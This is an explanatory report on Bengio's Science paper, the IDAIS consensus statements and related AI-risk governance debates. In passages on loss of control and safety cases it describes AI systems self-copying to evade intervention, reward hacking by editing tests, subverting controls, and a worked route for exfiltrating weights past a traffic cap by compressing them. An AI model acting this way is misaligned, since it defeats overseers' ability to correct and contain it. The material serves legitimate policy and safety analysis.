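# Yoshua Bengio's policy papers and public statements on extreme AI risk, 2023 to 2026

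## What are these documents, and in what capacity did Bengio sign them?

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and a professor at the Université de Montréal. He helped develop deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that underlies today's AI systems. In 2018 he shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Since 2023 he has argued that AI could cause mass deaths or escape human control, and that governments should prepare before it can. He has made most of that case through a policy paper, a series of joint statements, and a campaign for a California bill. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which he wrote with Hinton and other colleagues, appeared in the journal *Science* in 2024. He signed the joint statements with other Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS).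 The bill, SB 1047, would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

Bengio holds several posts that are easy to mix up. Mila, the AI research institute he founded in Montreal, lists him as founder and scientific adviser. openparliament.ca (2024) recorded him as Mila's scientific director when he appeared before a Canadian parliamentary committee on 5 February 2024, but Hugo Larochelle has since taken over that job. Bengio's website now lists him as co-president and scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which surveys the evidence and grew out of the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. He co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel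 Peace Prize winner.

LawZero gives Bengio a stake that he did not have when he signed the 2023 and 2024 documents. He launched it in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Fortin (2026) reported in *ALL IN 2026* that in September 2026 Canada and Germany promised it up to 300 million dollars. When Bengio asks governments today to pay for safer AI, he is also asking them to fund the kind of work his own organisation does, though that doesn't make him wrong.

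### The vocabulary

Frontier AI means the few most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, usually the most expensive to train. Which systems qualify changes over time. In March 2023, Bengio signed an open letter asking labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In late 2026, nobody would call a model as powerful as GPT-4 frontier AI.

An extreme risk is a risk of harm on the scale of a whole society or worse, including mass deaths and irreversible loss of human control over AI. Biased hiring software does real damage, but the term doesn't cover it. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals nobody intended and people can no longer correct or stop them. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, the press release for the *Science* paper, describes one way this could happen, in which a system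 gains people's trust, acquires resources, influences decision-makers and copies itself across servers around the world to avoid human intervention. A chatbot that gives bad answers is still under human control because its owner can withdraw it.

A capability threshold is a measured level of ability at which a model becomes subject to stricter safety duties. Suppose a regulator sets one at "can break into a major operating system without human help". The developer runs a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something hazardous. If the model breaks in, the developer must do more than the ordinary rules require, perhaps delay the release or restrict who can use it. An if-then commitment is a company's voluntary promise to take such a step if its model reaches a threshold. A red line is stricter because it marks a behaviour or capability that should not be allowed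 in any AI system. A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay within set limits. It places the burden of proof on the developer rather than the regulator.

### Timeline

The *Science* paper began as a preprint by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* came out a week before the Bletchley summit. TIME first described it as an open letter and later corrected this. The mistake is understandable, since Bengio had already signed two short public statements that year. He signed the letter calling for a pause in March, and a one-sentence declaration in May that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

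| Date | Document or event | Bengio's part |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | Preprint of the policy paper, 24 authors | First author |
| 31 October 2023 | First dialogue, Ditchley Park near Oxford | Convener and signatory |
| 10–11 March 2024 | Second dialogue, Beijing | Signatory |
| 20 May 2024 | *Science* paper, 25 authors, the day before the AI summit in Seoul | First author |
| August 2024 | Letter in support of SB 1047 | Signatory |
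| 5–8 September 2024 | Third dialogue, Venice | Signatory |
| January 2025 | First *International AI Safety Report* | Chair |
| 22–25 July 2025 | Fourth dialogue, Shanghai | Unclear |
| 3 February 2026 | Second *International AI Safety Report* | Chair |
| 17–19 April 2026 | Fifth dialogue, London | Participant |
| 1 July 2026 | Preliminary report of the UN panel | Co-chair |
| September 2026 | Speech to the UN Security Council | Speaker |
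| October 2026 | Open letter for an international AI regulator | Signatory |

The dialogues' web page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, marks Bengio as a signatory at Oxford, Beijing and Venice. Its account of Shanghai lists Hinton, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell of Berkeley among those present but not Bengio, though its labels for that meeting look incomplete. A Chinese-language account of the London meeting from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), reports that Bengio attended and that the participants drafted and signed the statement together, but it does not list their names.

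### Four kinds of document

These texts carry different sorts of authority, and people who cite them often blur the differences.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) is a four-page policy paper in *Science*. Oxford's research archive lists it as peer reviewed. Peer reviewers can check whether an argument is coherent and whether the cited work supports it. They had no new experiment to check, and they could not certify that untried policies would work. The paper has at least 232 citations in the Scopus database, which is a sign of attention but not necessarily agreement, since critical citations count too.

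Scientists negotiate a dialogue statement over a few days, until they have wording they are willing to sign. Because anyone can refuse, the text tends towards what everyone present can accept, and an omission may hide a disagreement. The statement does show that people living under rival governments will sign the same text, but it doesn't bind those governments or the signatories' employers. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, signed the Beijing statement, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the Venice one, without committing their companies to anything. The Safe AI Forum, the nonprofit behind the meetings, takes no money from corporate AI labs.

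Endorsing a bill is a cruder way to express a view, because legislators write the text and supporters can only say yes or no to it. The August 2024 letter is therefore good evidence that Bengio preferred SB 1047 to no law at all, but weak evidence that he would have drafted the same law himself.

The evidence reports include the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). It draws on more than 100 experts, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report makes no policy recommendations, and it carries a disclaimer that its contents do not necessarily represent the views of its chair, Bengio. Citing it as support for a licensing scheme or a pause is therefore a misuse.

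Bengio campaigns on AI risk, which raises the question of whether he can chair a neutral survey of it. There are real checks on his influence. Staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reviewed drafts, and the senior advisers include Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a well-known sceptic of catastrophic forecasts. But Bengio oversaw the survey from beginning to end and had ultimate responsibility for it. Its scope also moved towards his own concerns. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, while the 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on risks at the frontier, after what he describes as extensive consultation. A reader can trust the survey's summary of the research on loss of control while recognising that giving the subject more space was an editorial choice.

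The UN panel follows the same rule. Mila reports that its 40 experts, from 37 countries, work in a personal capacity, and that Bengio and Ressa left out recommendations to keep the work from becoming politicised. They also left out military uses of AI. The panel's central finding was that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. Less than three months later, Bengio addressed the Security Council in a very different tone. He said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that the leading companies admit that their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". Bengio chairs the panel, but only its report has the backing of the other 39 experts.

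### What "from Mila" means

The institutions listed on the *Science* paper are affiliations, but news reports and catalogues sometimes describe the paper as coming from Mila. Scimex's listing for journalists, *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, credits it to Oxford, Mila and the Université de Montréal. Academics list their workplace to identify themselves and give the institution credit, and no board has to vote on the paper's contents. Bengio listed Mila, as did Sören Mindermann, one of the two corresponding authors (who handle correspondence about the paper). Mindermann also listed Oxford, where the other corresponding author, Jan Brauner, was based.

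Toronto's Vector Institute came close to giving the paper institutional backing. Five authors had ties to the institute, and its research director called the recommendations "an excellent starting point for forward progress" in the institute's *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024).

Mila has spoken on policy in its own name. It has welcomed Canada's national AI strategy, and in November 2024 it hosted the launch of the Canadian AI Safety Institute (Mila, 2024). It also runs an AI policy fellowship and a group called the AI Safety Studio. It is unclear whether Mila ever took a formal position on the *Science* paper, the dialogue statements or SB 1047, and an affiliation line is not enough to tell. Some later documents address this ambiguity explicitly. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists Bengio under Mila on the steering committee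 and states that contributors' views are their own and not necessarily those of their organisations.

LawZero makes the label even harder to interpret. Mila incubated LawZero, according to the World Economic Forum's *Yoshua Bengio*, and the November 2026 article in Be Giant credits LawZero's honest AI to Mila in its opening lines, then to LawZero in a picture caption.

### The 25 authors

Nineteen of the paper's 25 authors work in computer science or AI. They include Hinton and Yao, who both won the Turing Award; Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; Dawn Song, a leading computer security researcher; and specialists in computer vision and in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and reward. The other six are the historian Yuval Noah Harari; the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who won the Nobel Prize in economics and died before the paper was published; the legal scholar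 Gillian Hadfield; the public policy scholar Xue Lan; the political scientist Gao Qiqi; and the policy researcher Ashwin Acharya.

Seven authors worked mainly in the United States at the time, six in Canada, four in China, four in Britain, two in Israel and one in Germany, while Mindermann split his time between Oxford and Montreal. None worked in India, Africa or Latin America. Having four authors in China is unusual for a paper of this kind and gives it much of its diplomatic value.

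Russell told TIME that the group wanted to offer clear thinking "reasonably free of influence from vested interests". The qualifier matters because several members had ties to industry. Jeff Clune declared that he advises Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan joined the same company after the group wrote the manuscript. Hadfield was a senior policy adviser to OpenAI until 2023. Shai Shalev-Shwartz is chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and Pieter Abbeel, Trevor Darrell and Song each declared a role in a start-up. It is hard to say which way these ties would push anyone. Strict rules for frontier AI could cost Google DeepMind money or protect it from smaller rivals, and would barely affect a maker of driver-assistance systems.

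### A consensus of whom?

The authors call their work a "consensus paper", but in the abstract of the final version they write that researchers lack consensus on how exactly extreme risks arise and how to manage them. That statement is not in the October 2023 abstract, so they added it between then and publication in *Science*.

The two statements are compatible because they are about different groups. The 25 authors agree on a list of priorities, but the field at large does not. The word "consensus" can mislead when it isn't clear whose consensus is meant. The University of Oxford announced an "expert consensus paper", which a reader could easily take to mean that AI experts in general had reached agreement. TIME was more careful in 2023. It described the proposals as the consensus of policy researchers who were already "concerned by extreme risks", and noted that the proposals were not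 new.

People who co-sign a text select themselves, so their number does not show what share of researchers agree with it. Of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, for example, Bengio and Hinton signed, while LeCun has publicly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. If 10,000 researchers knew the subject well and only 5% accepted the paper's priorities, those 500 people could still fill the author list twenty times over. If 80% accepted them, the list might look the same. Measuring the share would require a survey with a known sample.

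The list does refute the claims that only outsiders or cranks worry about extreme risks, and that only Westerners do. It also shows that some people will sign a measured text after passing over a more alarming one. Abbeel, for example, had not signed the open letters earlier in 2023, but told TIME that he joined this time because the text's cautiously optimistic tone fitted his own view.

The later documents are not independent endorsements either. Eight of the 25 authors have also signed dialogue statements. Six of them, including Bengio and Mindermann, worked on or advised the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, and seven sat on the 14-member steering committee of the *Singapore Consensus*. Similar warnings in the four documents therefore come from many of the same people. This overlap matters least for the evidence reports, since governments nominated much of the safety report's advisory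 panel, but those reports make no recommendations.

Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reported the October 2026 appeal. Its 400 names are sixteen times as many as on the *Science* paper, but we still can't tell from them how many scientists would have declined to sign.

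## What does the Science paper argue, and which of its demands have been met?

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* rests on five premises. The first two are that AI may outperform people in many critical fields by the end of the 2030s and that companies are building systems that act on their own. The others are that training can leave those systems with goals nobody intended, that people may then fail to correct them or may hand them power anyway, and that safety research is far behind. A sceptic can reject any of these, and the paper's plan looks much less urgent if one of the first few is wrong.

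### The premises and their critics

Bengio and his co-authors mostly extrapolate from trends to predict AI capabilities. When they wrote, spending on training the best models was tripling each year, while AI chips were becoming 1.4 times as cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times as efficient each year. Together, these trends increased effective computing power about tenfold a year. Tech companies also had the cash to make their latest training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger, which would take four to six years if spending kept tripling.

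These are all inputs, though, and ten times the computing power may not produce ten times the ability. Bengio and his co-authors admit that nobody knew how long the missing abilities would take to develop, but argue that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. This argument is persuasive for cheap preparations, such as hiring experts, but less persuasive for a licensing system that would slow useful work even if the danger never came. Evidence since 2024 has strengthened their case. They expected AI to speed up AI research, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has now measured this at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

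The premise that AI systems would act autonomously had less evidence behind it in 2024. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* could only point to how quickly developers had adapted GPT-4 to browse the web, run chemistry experiments and operate other software. A critic could fairly reply that a chatbot with tools is still a chatbot. That objection no longer holds, now that AI companies use agents in their own work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from these agents.

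Unintended goals can arise in two ways. The reward used in training usually misses part of what the developer wants: if a company rewards a coding agent whenever a program passes its tests, editing the tests earns the same reward as fixing the program. Training data also never covers every situation, so a system that behaved well in training may do something else in a new setting. Bengio and his co-authors argue that more capable systems get better at exploiting weak tests, for instance with false but convincing output, so these faults become harder to find. This is their reply to the objection that the faults are ordinary bugs, which companies fix because customers won't pay for broken products. There is now some direct evidence. The evaluation group Apollo Research has studied OpenAI's models with the company, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes models that increasingly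 favoured the grader's preferences over the user's instructions as reinforcement learning went on. This is the mechanism the Science paper described, though it is far from a plot to seize power.

"Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress" describes two ways people could lose control of AI. First, they may not be able to simply switch off a misbehaving system. Computer worms have spread and avoided detection for decades, and a capable AI that helps write the world's software could plant weaknesses in it to exploit later. Second, people could hand over control under competitive pressure, without any plotting by the AI. Suppose an AI's lending decision costs two cents and a human check costs $20. A bank that drops the checks can undercut one that keeps them, and after some years nobody is left who could take the job back. Armies would face the same pressure to replace human decisions with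 AI.

The last premise relies on an estimate that 1 to 3% of AI publications are about safety. Publication counts are a poor measure, since companies keep much of their work private and a paper on making models more reliable could count as either safety or capabilities research. The better argument is that developers can raise capabilities by buying more computing power, while safety problems need dedicated research and perhaps a few breakthroughs. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He had just quit, so he isn't neutral, but he had firsthand knowledge from working on the safety team.

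### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the best-developed rival view a year after the *Science* paper. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because organisations had to rebuild their work around them. They also argue that however capable an AI system is, it gets power only if people grant it, and people usually want to see a record of reliability first. They therefore favour making society more resilient to shocks over restrictions that would concentrate AI in a few hands.

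The main disagreement is about how competition affects firms that delegate to AI too early. Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets and regulators to punish these firms, whereas Bengio and his co-authors expect rivals to copy them. Hospitals and banks do adopt AI slowly, but slow adoption offers less protection inside an AI company, which uses its own models first. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst loss-of-control risks may arise during internal use, long before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during such internal work. The incident is weak evidence about ordinary use, however, because the agents were running with reduced safeguards in a cybersecurity test, as OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains.

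### Present harms, and the opposite complaint

Some critics don't dispute the premises but object that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Bengio and his coauthors reply that people don't have to choose between addressing present and future harms, because the two often share causes and remedies. For example, a model's opacity makes it hard to spot both a biased loan decision and a deceptive agent. Bengio, who had worked on AI's immediate harms for years, also called ethics versus safety a false choice in an interview with the journalist Garrison Lovely.

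The reply holds for measures like incident reporting, which help with both. It is weaker when resources such as officials' time or pages in a report are scarce. Bengio faced that trade-off when the 2026 safety report dropped bias and privacy.

Other critics find the paper too mild. Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, cite it in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* on the danger of losing control of AI. They regard lightly regulated private development as extremely unsafe. Bengio and his co-authors want governments to be able to halt development if worrying capabilities appear, whereas Barnett and Scher want governments to build the legal and technical means for a worldwide halt and then use them.

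### What the research agenda asks for

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" lists nine research problems and argues that five of them, which concern building AI that is reliably safe, need breakthroughs. Researchers must learn to oversee systems that can produce convincing falsehoods, make models behave predictably in new situations, understand their inner workings, and build AI that reflects the values of the many populations it will affect. They must also prepare for failures so far seen mainly in theory or the laboratory, such as a system that takes control of its own reward.

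The remaining four would help governments manage risk, or limit the damage when safety work fails. They are tests for dangerous capabilities, tests of how likely a model is to use them, methods for assessing risk in society rather than in a lab, and defences against AI-enabled attacks. AI will eventually get around the defences humans make, so defenders will need powerful AI of their own, which they can't trust without progress on the first five problems.

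A dangerous-capability evaluation can show that a model is able to break into a computer, but a failed attempt shows only that the model failed with those prompts and tools. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and every one fails. The true success rate could still be about 1%, since a model with that rate would fail all 300 about 5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would expect ten successes. The risk could be higher if the attacker knows better tricks than the testers, or if the model recognises the test and behaves differently.

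"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" calls for large safety margins because tests can miss what a model is able to do. For example, a regulator who wants to prevent models from breaking into computer systems unaided should apply stricter rules before a model manages this in a test, perhaps when it succeeds with a few hints. Better tests would justify a smaller margin.

### One-third of the budget

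*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* calls on major tech companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on AI safety and ethical use. It describes this as comparable to spending on capabilities, but the comparison is loose, since one-third is only half of what capabilities would get if they received the rest of the budget. Bengio later wanted companies to invest as much in safety research as in performance, according to Schwartz's *'AI Godfather' sounds the alarm on autonomous AI*, which reports his position before the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

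Either target depends on what counts. Take an imaginary company with an AI research budget of $9 billion, which would owe $3 billion under the one-third rule:

| What the company counts as safety | Added spending | Running share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Research on alignment, interpretability and dangerous capabilities | $0.45 billion | 5% |
| Monitoring its agents and protecting its models from theft | $1.05 billion | 17% |
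| Training models to refuse harmful requests, follow instructions and make fewer errors | $1.65 billion | 35% |

The company falls far short of the target on a narrow count and meets it on a broad one. The third row is the most debatable, since a model that follows instructions also sells better, but the paper's own list includes honesty and robustness. The size of the budget is just as debatable. If the accountants reclassify $6 billion of computing power as infrastructure, the research budget falls to $3 billion and the target to $1 billion, which the first two rows are enough to meet.

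No frontier company seems to publish a budget breakdown that would show whether it meets the one-third rule. Two figures from 2026 come closest. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, and $200 million would meet the one-third rule by itself only at a company with a research budget of $600 million or less. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If that means 20% on top of the compute used for the work being monitored, monitoring uses a sixth of the total. That is a lot of computing power, but it goes to operating the monitoring,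 while the paper called for research into better methods.

Bengio wrote in October 2026 that safety research has lost priority. The one-third demand is probably unmet, though its wording is loose enough that a company could claim otherwise by reclassifying its spending.

### Rules, reporting and outside auditors

Governments disagree about how fast AI will advance, so "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" proposes rules that adjust automatically. Strict requirements would take effect when AI reaches a capability milestone and relax if progress slows. The automatic trigger is meant to take the decision away from people under commercial pressure. Companies have voluntary versions of this, but they can rewrite them. Constantin reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, after its Astra model neared a critical threshold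 for cyberattacks. The new rules may well be stricter, but a company that can change its rules as its model approaches the threshold still controls the decision.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* also argues that governments need insight into what happens inside AI companies. It calls on regulators to mandate whistleblower protection, incident reporting, registration of frontier systems and monitoring of supercomputer use. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* bans retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. The company has run an anonymous hotline since April 2024, but its own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle the reports of possible violations. Nichols reported that the October 2026 open letter Bengio and Hinton signed still called for public disclosure of AI breaches, so its signatories evidently don't think current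 incident reporting is enough.

AI companies have changed their practices most on giving outsiders access to their models. Bengio and his co-authors ask regulators to require that auditors can work on site from the start of a model's development, inspect its internals and train it further to see what it can be made to do. Until recently, outsiders often had access only to the finished model, shortly before release. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and METR will publish its results. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

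OpenAI's terms are narrower than the employee-like access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised in September. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an unpaid six-week pilot with access to a handful of models and their raw written reasoning, and states that this is not comparable to an employee's access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

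Publication is a bigger problem than access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise in internal use, the public will learn the least about some of the riskiest models. Anthropic's evaluators see more, but they may not be able to publish more. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. All this is far more than outsiders had in 2024, but it depends on agreements with the companies, whereas the *Science* paper called for a legal duty.

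### Safety cases

Because tests can miss things, the authors want developers to make a safety case, as companies do in aviation and medical devices. Governments would set the acceptable level of risk, check the argument and hold the developer liable if its claims turn out false. A short, invented one might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | An agent working inside the company copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) to an outside server, beyond anyone's control. |
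| Claim | No agent can get a usable copy out during a 30-day deployment. |
| Evidence | The weights fill 1,000 gigabytes. Hardware caps outgoing traffic at 5 gigabytes a day, or 150 in total. Outside testers tried 200 times to beat the cap and failed. |
| What would falsify it | Someone finds a route around the cap, or shrinks a usable copy to under 150 gigabytes. |

A good reviewer would challenge the last line, because storing each weight in 2 bits instead of 16 cuts the file to 125 gigabytes, which fits under the cap. The company would then have to show that the shrunken model is useless, or lower the cap. Much of the appeal is that they can have this argument without settling how clever the agent is.

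Apollo's work at OpenAI has a similar structure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims Apollo will test: training did not reward models for subverting controls, strong tests do not provoke subversion, models have not attempted subversion in internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. The fourth claim supports the third, because a model that can hide its reasoning may have attempted subversion without being caught.

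OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treats complete safety cases as an aspiration. Anthropic publishes risk reports that come close to complete safety cases, and outsiders have checked them. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with access to the unredacted text.

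In a review published in May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. It did so because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations. On the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but the argument it relied on when it released the model was not sufficient by itself, so a regulator following the Science paper's rule would have sent the report back.

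### Liability, licences and the power to halt

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" calls for government measures that company promises can't replace. It argues that developers should be legally responsible for harms they could reasonably foresee and prevent. These include harms that foreseeably follow from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour nobody can predict, so a developer couldn't avoid liability by saying the particular accident was a surprise. For exceptionally capable systems, the paper says governments should be ready to license development, limit AI's autonomy in key social roles, require security that can withstand state-backed hackers, and stop development or deployment until protections are adequate.

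Company policy has moved towards the *Science* paper's milder demands. OpenAI now backs public institutions that test models before deployment, and government measures to help safety keep pace with capabilities. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* also serves as the safety framework that California law requires. Neither OpenAI's stated policy nor the framework gives officials the power to stop a training run.

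### If-then commitments and the race to the top

Because laws take time, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" asks companies to make if-then commitments in the meantime, promising specific safety measures if their systems show specific dangerous capabilities. These commitments should be detailed enough for outsiders to check. Regulators would then use the strongest ones to help set standards for all companies, which would encourage companies to compete on safety.

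AI companies have a poor record of keeping commitments that would put them at a disadvantage. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and the Center for AI Safety's organisers criticised that decision in a November statement calling the company unsafe. A commitment to pause alone disadvantages a company most when rivals are close behind, which is also when it would do the most good. It can also be hard to agree on whether the "if" condition of a commitment has been met. METR and Anthropic could look at the same models and disagree over whether they might have crossed a warning threshold.

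Companies have done better on less demanding promises. Mowshowitz recounts that Altman offered to have embedded evaluators in response to Anthropic's pledge to do so, which is the kind of race to the top that Bengio and his co-authors hoped for. OpenAI then delivered less than Altman had promised, but it had given few outsiders this much access before.

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and key staff who remained there endorsed his view (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). A month later Bengio (2026) published an appeal to the researchers he had trained, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He argued that safety teams aren't slowing the race enough and that their work sometimes conflicts with the main goal of releasing the next model. In 2024 the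 voluntary commitments were an interim measure until regulation arrived, but he also wrote that he does not expect sufficient regulation in time.

He concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He also has an interest in the outcome, since the same article describes LawZero as short of time and people. The appeal could also weaken the paper's proposal for safety cases, which are supposed to draw on developers' deep knowledge of their own systems. If the most careful employees leave, less careful ones will write them. Benton's move suggests a partial solution. He left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, whose staff now work inside Anthropic and publish their findings, except for what Anthropic redacts.

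## What have Chinese and Western scientists agreed at the International Dialogues on AI Safety?

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), scientists from China and the West try to agree on limits on AI that both sides could adopt. A government that halts its own AI developers gains little safety if a rival country's carry on. Bengio convened the first meeting in October 2023 with Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu now at Tsinghua University. The Safe AI Forum organises the series.

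Diplomats call this track II dialogue, in which experts with no official role talk across a political divide and can explore ideas their governments aren't ready to endorse. IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for people who run such meetings, describes participants who mostly have a technical background and don't officially represent their governments. Some IDAIS signatories come close to doing so, though. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, has signed at least three of the statements, and Ong Chen Hui, an executive at Singapore's media and technology regulator, signed the Venice statement.

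In Beijing, the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and to chief executives including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, but this did not commit them to anything. The scientists met Chinese officials and executives again after the Shanghai dialogue. The organisers' accounts of the first four meetings mention no comparable session with senior American officials.

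Bengio has signed all five statements. A copy of the organisers' website, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, lists him among the Shanghai signatories, which settles the doubt about whether he signed there. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that he also signed in London.

### What each statement added

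At Ditchley Park, 19 signatories asked governments to require developers to register any model above a certain capability threshold, including open-source copies. They also wanted independent audits and government monitoring of large data centres. Their toughest demand was that operators immediately shut down any AI system that crosses a red line, along with every copy of it (CHAI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023). This is feasible if the model runs only on its developer's servers, but once people have downloaded its weights, nobody can find and delete every copy. The London signatories later called releasing weights irreversible.

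In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists agreed on five red lines, which the Ditchley statement had left unspecified. To enforce them, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that each country write rules that meet a global standard. An international audit would check the rules, and countries that failed it would lose access to global markets. The Ditchley and Beijing statements both ask for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety, as does the *Science* paper.

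IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting that September, proposes an international body to prepare for emergencies. Through it, national AI safety authorities would agree on incident reporting, contingency plans and tripwires (warning signs that trigger a planned response). Developers would need a safety case before deploying models above set thresholds. For the most capable models, states could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training continued. The signatories also called for research into how one state could check another's claims, a subject neither earlier statement had covered.

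By July 2025 the scientists could point to evidence as well as forecasts. They stated in Shanghai that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Propensity is the stronger claim because it means that a system tends to do things like deceive people without being told to, and not only when a tester tells it to. The signatories asked for safety tests before release, monitoring before and after it, red lines that outsiders can verify, and AI that is safe by design, which is also LawZero's aim.

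The London statement of April 2026, which Tsinghua AIR published in full, is mostly about criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors misusing AI. The signatories want governments and developers to set thresholds for cyber capability that trigger testing and delayed release, and to put those thresholds in a legal compact instead of relying on voluntary promises. They also warn that, at troubleshooting laboratory work, frontier AI went from well below the level of PhD-level experts to outperforming them in two years. They therefore ask for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, and for developers to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data of open-weight models.

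The subject may have changed because terrorists threaten both the United States and China, and it is easier to agree on stopping them than on restraining either government. The London signatories propose no limits on how states may use AI in cyberattacks.

### The five red lines

The Beijing wording is short enough to set out almost in full:

| Red line | No AI system should … |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" |
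| Power seeking | "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" |
| Assisting weapon development | "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction"; nor should it "violate the biological or chemical weapons convention" |
| Cyberattacks | be able to "autonomously execute" cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" |
| Deception | "be able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross "any of the preceding red lines" |

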